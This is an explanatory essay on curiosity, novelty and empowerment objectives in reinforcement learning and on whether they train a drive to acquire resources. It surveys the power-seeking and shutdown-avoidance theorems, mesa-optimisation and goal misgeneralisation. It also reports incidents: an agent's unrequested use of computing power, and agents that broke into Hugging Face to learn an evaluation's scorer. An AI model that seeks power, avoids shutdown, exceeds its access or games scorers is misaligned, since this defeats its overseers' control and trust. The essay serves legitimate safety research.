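# Curiosity, novelty and skill-building objectives in AI agents, and whether they train a drive to acquire

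## Rewards, drives and the difference between them

In reinforcement learning, a program called the agent learns from a numerical score for what it does. The score usually stands for something the designers want, such as winning a game or solving a maths problem. Some researchers build agents that also score by reaching situations they have not met before, learning to predict their surroundings, gaining control over them, or adding to a stock of skills. This work is called intrinsic motivation or artificial curiosity. *Intrinsic Motivation in Reinforcement Learning* (Belikov, 2026) credits the field's first formal methods to Jürgen Schmidhuber, who was publishing on the subject by 1991. Engineers use such objectives mainly because outside feedback is often rare. An agent that must make several hundred correct moves before its first point has nothing to learn from until then, unless it gets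 a bonus for seeing new things.

The same objectives also raise the safety question of whether training might give an agent an acquisitive disposition, meaning a lasting tendency to gather access, resources, skills, information or control beyond what its task needs. Rewarding an agent for gathering seems the most direct way to produce this disposition, but whether it does depends on details of the objective that the word "curiosity" doesn't specify.

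### One maze, two rewards

Picture an agent in a maze of forty squares. At each moment it is in a *state* (here, the square it stands on) and takes an *action* (a step in some direction). The maze returns a new state and a *reward*, which is a number and may be zero. The agent's *policy* is the learned rule, usually a neural network, by which it chooses actions. An *episode* is one run from the start to a reset. Training adjusts the policy so as to raise the expected discounted return, which Belikov writes as

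$$J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t r_t\Big]$$

Here $\pi$ is the policy, $r_t$ is the reward at step $t$, and the expectation is an average over the runs the policy would produce. The discount factor $\gamma$ is above 0 and at most 1, and when it is below 1, later rewards count for less. With $\gamma = 0.9$, a reward of 1 counts for about 0.35 if it arrives after ten steps and about 0.04 after thirty.

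Suppose the maze has a door at its far end, and a side passage holds a key to a storeroom of twelve more squares. A *task reward* gives the agent 1 for reaching the door, which ends the episode, and 0 for everything else. The best policy is to take the shortest route to the door and leave the key.

In a second version, the same agent in the same maze gets no reward for the door and instead gets $1/\sqrt{n}$ each time it enters a square, where $n$ is the number of times it has entered that square so far. A first visit gives a reward of 1, a fourth gives 0.5 and a hundredth gives 0.1. This is an *intrinsic reward*, which Belikov defines as one that depends only on what the agent observes during its lifetime. The storeroom is now worth up to twelve points before discounting, so the key is worth a detour. The door ends the episode, so it is worth avoiding until the rest of the maze has become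 familiar.

The effect of the novelty reward then depends largely on whether the counts reset. If they persist throughout training, the reward shrinks until no route earns much more than any other. If they reset to zero at the start of each episode, the full tour with the key earns as much in the ten-thousandth episode as in the first, so training keeps reinforcing it.

Designers often combine task reward with intrinsic reward. *Causality in the human niche* (2025) gives the usual formulation, in which the agent maximises their sum. Without the task reward, an agent with a novelty bonus seeks only novel experiences. The same paper cautions that novelty may be the wrong model of human curiosity, since people seem to respond more to how fast their uncertainty falls than to uncertainty itself.

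One class of bonus provably leaves the best policy unchanged. In this class, the bonus for moving from state $s$ to state $s'$ is $\gamma\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$, where $\Phi$ is a fixed function that gives each state a number and is zero at the end of the episode. The discounted bonuses along any route sum to $-\Phi(s_0)$ because the intermediate terms cancel, and this total depends only on the starting state. Since every route collects the same total, the bonus can speed up learning without changing which policy is best. Ng and co-authors published this result in 1999, and *Enhancing Personalized Multi-Turn Dialogue with Curiosity Reward* (2025) cites it in connection with a bonus that encourages a language model to find out about its user. The result doesn't apply to the counting bonus in the maze, because that bonus depends on the agent's history as well as its position, and a detour through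 the storeroom raises the total.

### Open-endedness describes the output

Much of the current interest in such objectives comes from people who want systems that go on discovering things without a fixed finishing line. Hughes, Dennis and colleagues (2024), in *Open-Endedness is Essential for Artificial Superhuman Intelligence*, give that ambition a definition: a system is open-ended, from the perspective of an observer, if the sequence of artifacts it produces is both novel and learnable. An artifact can be anything the system turns out, such as an aircraft design, a proof or a policy. The observer has a model that predicts future artifacts from past ones, and $\ell(t,T)$ is the error of its prediction of artifact $T$ when it has seen the first $t$. Novelty requires that

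$$\forall t,\ \forall T>t,\ \exists T'>T:\ \mathbb{E}[\ell(t,T')] > \mathbb{E}[\ell(t,T)]$$

so that something harder to predict always lies further ahead. Learnability requires that

$$\forall T,\ \forall t<T,\ \forall T>t'>t:\ \mathbb{E}[\ell(t',T)] < \mathbb{E}[\ell(t,T)]$$

so that an observer who has seen more of the history predicts any given artifact better.

A system must be both novel and learnable to count as open-ended. A television showing random static is learnable for a while, but once the observer has worked out the statistics of the static, nothing new remains. A television that someone keeps switching to unrelated channels stays surprising, but the earlier channels don't help predict the next one. Whether a system is open-ended also depends on the observer and the length of time considered. A stream of aircraft designs may be open-ended for an engineering student, but a mouse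 could learn nothing from it and a sufficiently advanced alien would find nothing new in it. Hughes and colleagues discuss AdA, an agent that learns in a simulated 3D world with 25 billion possible task variants. Its novelty starts to level off after about a month of training, so they class it as open-ended only up to that point.

The definition concerns what a system produces, not the motives inside it. Hughes and colleagues count AlphaGo, the Go program that improved by playing against itself, as open-ended for human observers because it kept producing play that experts found surprising and could learn from, although its reward was for winning. The counting agent in the maze has a pure novelty reward, but its world runs out of novelty within minutes. Showing that a system is open-ended is therefore poor evidence that any policy in it has an acquisitive disposition. Hughes and colleagues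 do see hazards in such systems, including agents that satisfy the letter of their objective in unintended ways. They also note that open-ended systems often lack a well-defined objective for a designer to correct.

### Means and ends

Agents can also seek resources without being rewarded for acquiring them. In *The Basic AI Drives*, Omohundro (2008) argued that sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design will show certain "drives", meaning tendencies that are present unless explicitly counteracted. His standard example, which he used again in *Rational agents have universal drives* (2013), is a chess robot whose only goal is to win games. A rational robot would try to get more computing power, and money for books and tutors, because both would help it win, and it would break into computers if necessary. Bostrom (2012) generalised the point in *The Superintelligent Will* as the *instrumental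 convergence thesis*. It holds that many intelligent agents are likely to pursue certain things because they make success more likely for a wide range of final goals in a wide range of situations. His list includes self-preservation, stable goals, better cognition, better technology and more resources. He disliked the word "drive" because it suggests an inner urge, whereas people can have a practical reason to do something, such as file a tax return, without feeling any urge to do it. Alexander Turner and co-authors later formalised part of the argument with POWER, a measure of how much value a state offers on average across many possible reward functions.

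An agent that acquires things only as a means to other goals has limited reason to acquire them. Bostrom notes that in the standard formal models, a piece of information is worth the difference between how well the agent can do with it and how well it can do without it, so information that will never change a decision is worth nothing. He gives the example of the sea squirt, whose larva swims until it finds a suitable rock, attaches itself there for life, and digests part of its own brain.

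A reward for acquisition itself removes that limit, because an agent rewarded for every reduction in its uncertainty gains even from facts that no decision will ever use. In *Universal AI maximizes Variational Empowerment* (2025), Hayashi and Takahashi argue that power-seeking, which earlier writers treated as purely instrumental, can also arise intrinsically, from a drive to reduce uncertainty and keep options open. They extend the concern to an AI scientist that pursues truth only out of intellectual curiosity. Their argument is about Self-AIXI, a mathematical idealisation of a learning agent, and does not show what a finite network learns from finite training.

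The contrast between means and ends is less sharp than this suggests, for two reasons. First, an agent that acquires resources only as a means can still have very little to limit it. Bostrom imagines an agent whose only goal is to make 32 paperclips. Once it has made them, it can still use extra resources to check the count again and again, and if it gives up nothing to get them, it has no reason to stop. Second, most curiosity rewards do not reward possession. The counting agent in the maze earns nothing for holding the key. It fetches the key to reach the unseen squares behind the lock, which is the same kind of instrumental reasoning as the chess robot's, though it applies to nearly every lock the agent could meet. The key becomes an end only if the objective scores control or resources as such.

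### Why a reward is not yet a goal

Turner (2022), in *Reward is not the optimization target*, disputes the assumption made so far that an agent will seek acquisition if its reward favours acquisition. On his account, reward is a signal that changes the network. The learning algorithm strengthens whatever computations led to the rewarded action, and those computations need not have been about reward. Suppose a person presses a button to reward a robot each time it drops litter in a bin. This strengthens the computations for recognising, grabbing and binning litter. If the robot later works out that the button changes its network, it has no evident reason to seize the button, because thoughts about the button never led to an action that training reinforced.

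Turner rejects the common objection that training must produce agents that aim at reward because it selects for high reward. By the same reasoning, evolution's selection for genetic fitness would have produced people who aim at fitness, but it produced people who care about food, friends and dogs. Selecting for reward equally selects for anything that reliably accompanies reward in training.

His claim is about model-free policy-gradient methods, which adjust a network directly towards actions that preceded reward. Some simpler algorithms are proven to converge on the reward-maximising policy, but the proofs assume exploration so thorough that no real agent could survive it. He expects capable agents to value reward itself, but only weakly and secondarily. He left aside language models, which are trained on a great deal of text, some of it about rewards, before reinforcement learning. He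 argues from mechanism and analogy rather than from experimental results.

Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019), in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, had drawn a related distinction between what a system is optimised to do and what it optimises for. A designer optimises a bottle cap to keep water in, but the cap doesn't optimise for anything. A trained network may be like the cap, with a set of reflexes that score well in training. It may also search through possible plans for ones that meet an internal objective, in which case they call it a *mesa-optimiser*. Training produces this internal objective (the mesa-objective), which can differ from the objective used in training (the base objective). Their example is another maze, in which every door is red during training and the agent gets a reward of 1 for reaching a door. In a new maze with blue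 doors and assorted red objects, the agent may head for the doors or for the red objects, because nothing in training distinguished the two goals.

Their analysis also suggests when a learned objective is more likely. Let $P$ be the total optimisation effort spent in training, $N$ the number of situations that each need a different policy, $x$ the effort the trained system spends on each situation as it meets it, and $f(x)$ the training effort needed to build that ability in. The effort that reaches each situation is then

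$$\frac{P - f(x)}{N} + x$$

and as $N$ grows the first term shrinks, which leaves $x$ to do the work. Training across very many different environments should therefore favour systems that search for themselves. Hubinger and colleagues call this a toy model, and in 2019 they judged that existing systems did not produce dangerous mesa-optimisers. Still, a programme that keeps generating new environments for its agents is pushing $N$ upwards.

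These arguments weaken the inference that a reward for novelty produces an agent that values novelty, since the maze agent may have learned only to pick up keys and try them in locks. They also weaken the inference that the agent will stop fetching keys once the reward fades. If the counts run through training and the reward shrinks to zero, the habit may remain, because a reward of zero doesn't push the policy in any direction. The agent may go on collecting keys in a new building with the reward switched off. Turner allows, however, that when an agent trains on many different tasks, all of them reinforce whatever they have in common. Across a thousand different mazes under a novelty reward, the common element is exploration.

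### Four questions to ask of any such system

A drive can sit in the search procedure (the outer process that selects, stores or trains agents), the prompt, the reward or the learned policy. A search procedure can be switched off, a prompt can be edited, and rewards normally act only during training. A drive in the policy stays with the agent wherever it is deployed, and the way to find one is to remove the other three and watch what the agent does. For example, Voyager, a Minecraft agent built on a language model, accumulates skills, but Hughes and colleagues point out that it improves without any update to the model's parameters, so this accumulation is no sign that training has put a new drive into the network.

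An objective is *satiable* if its reward stops or fades once the agent has gained enough. Whether an objective is satiable can depend on small changes in its definition. In a finite maze, a novelty reward based on visit counts is satiable if the counts last for the agent's lifetime, but not if they reset. An agent rewarded for failing to predict what it sees can keep earning reward from television static forever, whereas one rewarded for what it learns has no more to gain once it knows the statistics of the static.

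The third question is whether the objective extends past one episode. If the return stops at the reset, training doesn't reward anything that would help only afterwards, and a hoard that vanishes with the episode is of limited concern. The objective can extend further if the reward keeps count over a lifetime, or if a memory or store of skills survives the reset. In 2019 Hubinger and colleagues described a network that carries information from one episode to the next as completely hypothetical. Agents such as Voyager now get a similar effect by saving skills to an outside library. A learned objective that extends across updates to the agent's own parameters is more serious. *Institutional AI* (2026) explains that such a system might have reason to behave well during training for the sake of what comes later, and to seek power to avoid modification or shutdown.

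The last question is whether holding more resources raises the reward, and for how long. In the maze with lifetime counts, the key is valuable only until the storeroom is familiar. If the reward were instead the number of squares the agent could reach from its current position, the key would be valuable for as long as the agent held it, and a second key would be valuable too.

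## Agents trained on task rewards, and the power-seeking theorems

An agent trained on a task reward has reason to collect keys, passwords or spare servers only as a means to its task, so it serves as the comparison for agents rewarded for exploring or gaining control. Omohundro and Bostrom argued informally that collecting such resources as a means to other goals would be common. *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019) turned part of their argument into theorems. It proved that in many environments, more reward functions favour keeping options open than favour closing them off. Predicting what any particular trained agent will do from this result takes several further steps.

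### Averaging over goals

Turner and colleagues start from the idea that power is the ability to achieve a wide range of goals. In their setting a goal is a reward function $R$, which gives each state a fixed number. They define the POWER of a state $s$ as

$$\text{POWER}_{\mathcal D}(s,\gamma) = \frac{1-\gamma}{\gamma}\;\mathbb{E}_{R\sim\mathcal D}\big[V^*_R(s,\gamma) - R(s)\big]$$

Here $\mathcal D$ is a probability distribution over the reward functions the agent might have, and $V^*_R(s,\gamma)$ is the highest expected discounted return any policy could earn from $s$ under reward function $R$. Subtracting $R(s)$ leaves out the reward for the agent's current state, which it can't influence. The factor in front turns the remaining sum into a weighted average of future rewards, so POWER stays finite as $\gamma$ approaches 1. A state has high POWER if an agent starting there could do well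 on average across reward functions drawn from $\mathcal D$.

Suppose an agent at a fork can go left to state A or right to junction J. If it goes to A, it stays there forever and collects A's reward at every step. From J, it can continue to B, C or D and stay there forever. Each state's reward is drawn independently and uniformly between 0 and 1. From A, the agent can only go on collecting A's reward, which averages 1/2, so A has a POWER of 1/2. From J, it can pick the best of three end states, and the largest of three such rewards averages 3/4, so J has a POWER of 3/4.

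How often is going right the better choice? After dividing both returns by a common factor, going left is worth $r_A$ and going right is worth $(1-\gamma)r_J + \gamma\max(r_B, r_C, r_D)$. A uniform random number falls below a value $x$ between 0 and 1 with probability $x$, so the chance that right wins is simply the average of the second expression:

$$P(\text{right}) = (1-\gamma)\tfrac{1}{2} + \gamma\,\tfrac{3}{4} = \tfrac{1}{2} + \tfrac{\gamma}{4}$$

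An agent that cares almost entirely about the next step goes right about half the time. At $\gamma = 0.9$ it goes right 72.5% of the time, rising toward 75% as $\gamma$ approaches 1. That limit doesn't depend on the uniform distribution, because in the long run only the four end states matter, each is equally likely to be the best, and three of them lie to the right.

Suppose a designer wants the agent in A, and sets a reward of 1 for A and 0 for everything else. The agent goes left at any discount factor above 0, even though J would serve most other goals better.

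### Counting rearrangements

This example assumes independent random rewards only for simplicity. Turner and colleagues don't need that assumption, because they compare each reward function with the functions produced by shuffling which state gets which reward. They call the set of all these functions the original function's *orbit*.

Suppose a reward function favours going left in the long run, so that A has the highest reward of the four end states. Swapping the rewards of A and B gives a reward function that favours going right. Every reward function that favours left has its own partner of this kind, so within an orbit those that favour left can never outnumber those that favour right. In the theorems, "most" means that for any reward function, at least as many of its rearrangements favour the larger branch as favour the smaller one. For example, with a reward of 1 for a single end state,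 the agent goes left in the one arrangement that rewards A and right in the three that reward B, C or D.

The argument works whenever relabelling states in pairs turns the smaller branch's set of options into part of the larger branch's. Turner and colleagues prove one version that holds at every discount factor but requires a symmetry few environments have. Another version, for agents that maximise average reward over an unlimited future, applies to many more environments. It also covers shutdown, which designers often model as a single end state the agent can't leave. Since the rest of the environment usually offers many places to end up, most reward functions make it best to avoid shutdown. In Pac-Man, with a ghost to the left and open maze to the right, most reward functions favour going right, although most of them don't resemble the game's actual score.

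Turner and colleagues prove their results only for optimal policies in finite environments that the agent can fully observe. They conjecture that such policies would accumulate resources at the expense of other agents. They also describe an environment in which seeking POWER is suboptimal for most reward functions. This can happen because POWER is an average, which a few reward functions with very high returns can raise, whereas "most" counts every reward function equally.

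### From optimal agents to trained ones

Trained agents are rarely optimal, so *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (Turner and Tadepalli, 2022) replaces optimality with a weaker property. It treats a decision-making procedure, which can include the training of a network, as a function that takes a parameter, such as a reward function, and returns a probability for each outcome. The procedure is *retargetable* from one set of outcomes to another if, whenever it favours the first set, some shuffle of the parameter makes it favour the second. If $n$ different shuffles do this and never produce the same result twice, then every orbit contains at least $n$ times as many parameters that favour the second set as favour the first. At the fork, three such shuffles swap A's number with that of B, C or D, so the ratio is three to one.

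Their simplest case is Pac-Man with three possible endings: death, a cherry and an apple. There are six ways to assign the values 10, 5 and 0 to these endings, and a fruit has the highest value in four of them. A procedure that picks an ending at random is also trivially retargetable, because it picks a fruit two times in three whatever the values are, but one that always chooses death is not.

*Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* uses *Montezuma's Revenge*, an Atari game in which rewards are far apart, as an example for learning agents. Suppose the agent's score depends on the items it holds at the end of an episode, with one value for a key and another for a sword. The first room has a key, and the sword is several rooms away. An algorithm that can explore those rooms will train an agent that stays in the first room if keys are worth more and leaves if swords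 are worth more, so swapping the two values retargets the agent. DQN, an algorithm from 2015, never learns to leave the first room, so no choice of values can make its agent get the sword. Go-Explore, an algorithm built for exploration, probably can retarget its agents this way.

Exploration therefore matters even when it isn't the goal. An agent that explores well is more likely to discover that leaving the room, or obtaining some resource, serves its task. So a curiosity bonus could lead an agent to acquire more as a means to its task, without making it value acquisition for its own sake. Turner and Tadepalli speculate that more capable training methods will generally be more retargetable, but they have no theorem showing this.

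Their results still don't address Turner's own point, in *Reward is not the optimization target*, that a trained agent may not pursue its reward. Krakovna and Kramar (2023), in *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents*, address this by assuming only that the agent learns some goal, which they represent as a reward function, and that its behaviour in training was optimal for that goal. They call the set of all such goals the *training-compatible goal set*. In the video game CoinRun, for example, the coin was always at the end of the level during training, so the agent's behaviour was compatible with both reaching the coin and reaching the end. When researchers moved the coin, the agent ran past it to the end.

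Krakovna and Kramar then place the agent in a new situation, where it can shut down or carry on but can reach no state that it saw in training. Training did not constrain the rewards of these new states, so shuffling them produces another compatible goal. If a goal makes shutdown the best choice, the shutdown state must have a higher reward than any state the agent could visit repeatedly. Swapping the shutdown reward with that of one of these repeatable states makes the agent avoid shutdown, because it can now collect the higher reward repeatedly. With $n$ repeatable states, at least $n/(n+1)$ of the compatible goals lead the agent to avoid shutdown. That is three in four with three states, as at the fork, and 99% with 99.

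A state counts towards $n$ only if the agent's expected discounted number of visits to it is more than one. For a state that takes ten steps to reach and in which the agent can then stay, this number is $\gamma^9/(1-\gamma)$, which is about 3.9 at $\gamma = 0.9$ and about 0.004 at $\gamma = 0.5$, so an agent that plans further ahead has more reasons to stay switched on.

The weakest assumption is that training picks a goal uniformly at random from the compatible set. Krakovna and Kramar call this a simplification and ask for further work on how likely it is to hold. It is also a strong assumption that the agent can reach no familiar state, since most new situations partly resemble old ones.

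### Why a novelty bonus falls outside the theorems

None of these results apply to the counting agent in the maze. Each theorem about reward functions assumes that every state has a fixed reward, and the proofs work by swapping rewards between states, but the counting agent's reward for a square shrinks with every visit. Turner and colleagues also consider only policies that always choose the same action in a given state, whereas the best policy for a novelty bonus depends on where the agent has already been.

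One can fix this by including the visit history in the state. Each state then consists of a square and the visit counts for every square, and the bonus becomes a fixed function of the state. The theorems about optimal policies require a finite number of states, so the counts must be capped. Even with a cap of 10, forty squares allow $11^{40}$ combinations of counts, which is more than $10^{41}$.

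The theorems may then apply, if the enlarged environment has the right symmetries, but we can learn little about novelty from them. Nearly all rearrangements of a novelty bonus over those states assign rewards without any pattern and don't encourage exploration, so what most of them favour is no guide to what the novelty bonus itself favours. The version for unlimited futures also ignores any reward that eventually fades, as a novelty bonus with lifetime counts does.

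The theorems are most useful when an agent's objective is unknown. The designer of a curiosity reward knows the objective and can work out directly what it favours, as with the key to the storeroom.

### Objections and replies

David Thorstad, a philosopher at Vanderbilt University, has made the most detailed case against reading these theorems as evidence of catastrophic risk. In *What power-seeking theorems do not show* (2024), he points out that power might be useful for most goals even if most agents don't pursue it, and that agents might pursue it without permanently disempowering humanity. Money would help with many of his own goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also values other people's welfare, fairness and the law. The theorems concern keeping options open and avoiding shutdown. The argument for catastrophic risk depends on agents pursuing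 power almost regardless of the harm to others, and Thorstad finds nothing in the mathematics to show that they would.

Joe Carlsmith, who wrote a long report on the risk from power-seeking AI, argues from the usefulness of power instead of counting reward functions. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (Tarsney 2025) quotes his view that power is useful for achieving objectives "almost by definition". An agent already doing something unintended in pursuit of a faulty objective will therefore generally have an incentive, other things equal, to gain and keep power. This argument starts from an agent whose goal has already gone wrong, so it doesn't need to assume random goals. But Thorstad has the same incentive to rob the bank, and his other values outweigh it. The disagreement is over whether an agent with a faulty objective would also have values strong enough to hold it back.

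Thorstad also objects that the counting leaves out the designers' choices. Suppose an agent can help an old lady, mug her, insult her or murder her. Most ways of rearranging these acts' true moral values among them favour something other than helping, but that is no reason to expect a tolerably moral agent to attack her. Turner and colleagues accept that designers try to specify good rewards, but answer that it may still be hard to find rewards that don't encourage harmful power-seeking. Thorstad replies that this difficulty needs an argument of its own. I think he is right, because a theorem that treats all arrangements of rewards alike can't be evidence about which of them designers will choose.

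His cleverest example replaces the single shutdown state with Dreamland, a large network of states that the agent can never leave and where it does only harmless things such as counting sheep. If Dreamland is big enough, it contains a copy of everything the agent could do elsewhere, and by the same theorems most reward functions favour going there. If a defender replies that a sophisticated agent would see all the states of Dreamland as much the same, then the number of states no longer matters, and the argument that agents avoid shutdown because it is only one state also fails. If the defender instead accepts that agents would go to Dreamland, designers have an easy way to make them harmless.

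Tarsney offers a partial reply to the sceptics. He replaces states and step-by-step rewards with decision trees that end in a finite set of outcomes. His agent maximises expected utility, with utilities assigned at random so that no outcome is favoured in advance. An agent has more power when it can bring about a wider range of probability distributions over outcomes. If one choice makes available every distribution that another does, and others too, the agent is more likely to take it. If that choice widens the range in every direction, the agent is practically certain to take it, and may accept some loss or risk to do so.

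Some familiar instrumental goals fit this pattern. An agent that survives can usually get whatever would have happened without it by doing nothing, so survival widens the range of outcomes it can reach. Information that takes no time or resources to gather never narrows that range, because the agent can always ignore it. An agent with an ordinary task therefore has a reason to gather information, though only where the information might change a decision, as Bostrom noted.

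Dreamland isn't a problem for these comparisons, because they depend on one range containing the other and not on the number of states. Dreamland's outcomes differ from those outside it, so neither range contains the other and the comparison gives no result. But it also gives no result for most real choices, since nearly every choice opens some possibilities and closes others.

Tarsney proves that no definition of power can remove this limit while still predicting the choices of random agents. Suppose there are four outcomes. One option lets the agent rule out any single outcome and leaves the other three equally likely. A second option lets it raise the probability of any single outcome to 1/2 and leaves the rest at 1/6 each. An agent that is content with everything except one disaster prefers the first option, which gives it an expected utility of 1 rather than 5/6. An agent that cares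 about only one outcome prefers the second, which gives it 1/2 rather than 1/3, so which option offers more power depends on what the agent wants.

The prediction that an agent will seek power is much firmer if the agent has a good chance of becoming able to bring about almost any outcome with near certainty, because almost every goal favours that position. Tarsney thinks instrumental convergence may be of little use for predicting what agents will do in a world of many competing powers, where seeking power is risky and means giving up other things they value. He also leaves open whether the goals of real AI systems will be anything like random, and under what conditions gaining power means taking it from others.

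### When a means becomes an end

When an agent acquires things only as a means to complete a task, the task limits what it acquires, though sometimes loosely. For example, the agent has no reason to collect a second key that opens nothing. *Intrinsification* is the process by which a means becomes an end, so that an agent that first gathered something because it led to reward comes to value it for itself. The task then no longer limits acquisition. The drive to acquire is part of the learned policy and can persist after the task that produced it has ended.

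*Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (Thorstad, 2026) describes an experiment by Langosco and co-authors, who trained an agent to open chests with keys. Training never rewarded collecting keys, but in new environments with plenty of them, the agent collected keys and ignored the chests. Turner's account of reinforcement suggests how this could happen. If fetching a key always comes before opening a chest, the reward for the chest also strengthens key-fetching. The experiment is a clear, small example of an agent pursuing a means without its original end, although the behaviour alone doesn't show whether the agent valued keys or had a strong habit of picking them up.

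Turner (2022), in *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence*, describes a larger version in which researchers train agents together on a broad range of tasks and reward them only for completing the tasks. The agents learn to value staying alive, gaining resources and forming coalitions, because these improved their performance in training. Turner uses the scenario as an illustration and calls it implausibly specific. In it, the same means help with many different tasks, which would make intrinsification more likely. Computing power, credentials and money are useful nearly everywhere, unlike a key that opens a chest in one game.

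Thorstad doubts that examples like the key collector scale up. He argues that the agent was very simple and that a system trained on text from nearly every field of human knowledge is much less likely to make the same mistake. He asked OpenAI's language model GPT-4o whether it would collect keys and leave the chests closed, and it answered that this would be inefficient because the game awards points for chests. This is evidence of what the model knows, but as Turner had already argued in his dissertation, an AI may know what people want and still not do it. Thorstad's stronger argument is that no known case of a goal generalising wrongly comes close to being catastrophic.

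In 2022 Turner and Tadepalli attributed the lack of danger from task-trained agents to their limited abilities, since the agents of the time couldn't learn the long sequences of actions needed to resist their designers. More recent agents have acquired things nobody asked them to. The technical paper on ROME, an agent from Alibaba, describes unrequested use of computing power. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, reported in August 2026 that the OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face during a security evaluation seemed to have done so mainly to learn how the evaluation's scorer worked. If METR is right, the break-in was a means to a better score, much like the chess robot's break-ins in Omohundro's example. Unrequested use of computing power is harder to interpret. It could be a step towards a reward, a mistaken attempt at one, or a habit that training had strengthened. Telling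 these apart would mean watching the agent when extra computing power wouldn't help with any task.

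## Novelty search and Go-Explore: exploration in the search procedure

Agents trained on a task acquire things because doing so helps with the task. Novelty search, an evolutionary algorithm, ignores the task. Evolutionary algorithms keep a population of agents, score each one, and make the next generation from mutated copies of the high scorers. The score normally measures progress towards a goal, but *Abandoning Objectives* (Lehman and Stanley, 2011) replaced it with a measure of how much an agent's behaviour differs from that of earlier agents.

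Lehman and Stanley's reason was that progress towards a goal can be a bad guide to reaching it. Someone caught in a Chinese finger trap gets free by pushing their fingers together, so a score that rewards pulling them apart would steer a search away from the solution. They call such a score *deceptive*, and argue that ambitious goals are especially prone to deception because it is hard to know in advance which intermediate steps lead to them.

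### How novelty search works

The designer first chooses a *behaviour description*, a list of numbers recording what an agent did in its episode. For a robot in a maze, Lehman and Stanley used only the place where it ended up. The designer also chooses a distance between two descriptions, which in the maze was the squared straight-line distance. The novelty of a behaviour $x$ is its average distance to its $k$ nearest neighbours:

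$$\rho(x) = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k}\text{dist}(x,\mu_i)$$

Here $\mu_i$ is the $i$-th nearest behaviour to $x$ among the current population and an *archive* of behaviours that were highly novel when they first appeared. If $\rho(x)$ is above a threshold, $x$ joins the archive. The agents with the highest novelty then reproduce. The algorithm checks whether an agent has reached the goal only to know when to stop.

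With $k = 2$, a robot that ends in an empty corner, 3 and 4 units from its two nearest neighbours, has a novelty of $(9+16)/2 = 12.5$. If an identical robot appears a hundred generations later, when the two nearest neighbours are each 1 unit away, its novelty is 1, although its network and behaviour are the same. Novelty therefore depends on the record as well as on the agent.

### The deceptive maze

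Lehman and Stanley tested the method on a simulated robot with six sensors for the distance to the walls and four for the direction of the goal. A small neural network turned these readings into movement. The networks were evolved with NEAT, an algorithm that starts with very simple networks and gradually adds nodes and connections. The mazes had dead ends that ran close to the goal, so scoring robots by their closeness to the goal would lead them into these dead ends.

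They ran three versions 40 times each, selecting robots to reproduce by novelty, by closeness to the goal, or at random. On the harder maze, novelty search produced a robot that reached the goal in 39 of the 40 runs, after testing about 35,000 robots on average. Selecting for closeness succeeded in three runs (another passage of the paper gives four), and random selection in four. On an easier maze, novelty and closeness both succeeded in every run, but novelty needed about 18,000 robots and closeness about 56,000. Random selection succeeded in only 21 runs on that maze.

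The advantage also appears on harder mazes. In the hardest maze tested in *Surprise Search for Evolutionary Divergence* (2017), novelty search succeeded in 48 of 100 runs, while selecting for closeness to the goal and selecting at random both failed in all 100. Surprise search, a related method that rewards departures from predicted behaviour, succeeded in 67 runs.

Novelty search depends heavily on the environment, though. When Lehman and Stanley removed two of the maze's outer walls, it solved the maze in only 5 of 100 runs, against 2 for a search that rewarded closeness to the goal. A robot could now score well by heading into the empty space in a slightly different direction from its predecessors, without learning anything about walls. The behaviour description matters too. When they described each robot only by its distance from the goal, which treats robots in quite different places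 as the same if they are equally far from it, novelty search solved the enclosed maze in 11 of 40 runs.

### What the selected robots learned

The successful robots typically drove straight through the maze to the goal, whichever method had evolved them. Selecting for novelty had produced robots that navigated well but showed no tendency to explore.

The set-up explains why. Each robot lived for one episode, and its sensors detected walls and the direction of the goal but not where earlier robots had ended up, so it could not seek places that were new to the search. The score also did not reward exploring during an episode. Because the description recorded only the end point, a robot that toured every corridor and returned to its starting point would score no better than one that never moved. Lehman and Stanley also tried descriptions that sampled a robot's position up to 200 times. With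 those, a full tour could earn a high score, but only until enough other robots had made similar tours.

Novelty search has no natural stopping point. Lehman and Stanley note that it could continue long after a robot reached the goal, producing robots that ended in slightly different spots. The novelty scores would shrink as the maze filled up, but the algorithm would still breed from whichever robots scored highest. A search procedure can therefore select for novelty indefinitely without any agent in it seeking novelty. A key would affect a robot's score only if it let the robot end its episode somewhere new.

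### Go-Explore, step by step

Like novelty search, Go-Explore keeps its record of novelty outside the agent, but it stores places to start from instead of agents to breed from. Ecoffet, Huizinga and colleagues (2021), in *First return, then explore*, designed it to fix two faults they saw in curiosity bonuses. In *detachment*, an agent explores part of one area, switches to another, and forgets how to get back to the first. In *derailment*, the random actions an agent takes to explore stop it from getting back to a distant place worth exploring from. Go-Explore remembers places and returns to them before it explores.

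1. Shrink each frame of the game to a small grey image, so that similar-looking frames fall into the same *cell*.
2. Keep an archive with one saved state for each cell, along with the score and the sequence of actions that led there.
3. Pick a cell from the archive, with probability proportional to $1/\sqrt{C+1}$, where $C$ is how often exploration has already visited it.
4. Return to that cell by reloading the saved state of the simulator.
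5. Take 100 random actions, repeating the previous action 95% of the time so that the agent moves in a consistent direction.
6. Add any new cells to the archive. If the agent reached a known cell with a higher score or by a shorter route, replace the old entry.
7. After about 2 billion frames, stop exploring and train a neural network on the best action sequences found.

The weight in step 3 is almost the same as the counting bonus in the maze of forty squares, which was $1/\sqrt{n}$ for the $n$-th visit. That bonus was a reward, so it changed the agent's policy. Go-Explore uses the weight only to choose where to restart. This choice depends on the relative sizes of the weights, so the preference for less familiar cells can persist as the weights shrink, whereas a reward would fade. A cell with no visits has a weight of 1 and a cell with 99 visits has a weight of 0.1, so the first is ten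 times as likely to be chosen. With 99 and 9,999 visits, the weights are 0.1 and 0.01, and the less-visited cell is still ten times as likely.

Step 7 is necessary because a stored sequence of button presses works only if the game responds identically every time. Ecoffet and colleagues used the *backward algorithm*, which starts the agent near the end of a successful sequence and trains it with reinforcement learning until it does as well as the sequence did. It then moves the starting point earlier and repeats, until the agent can play from the beginning. The reward throughout is the game's score. They call this stage *robustification* and ran it with "sticky actions", meaning the game sometimes repeats the agent's previous input.

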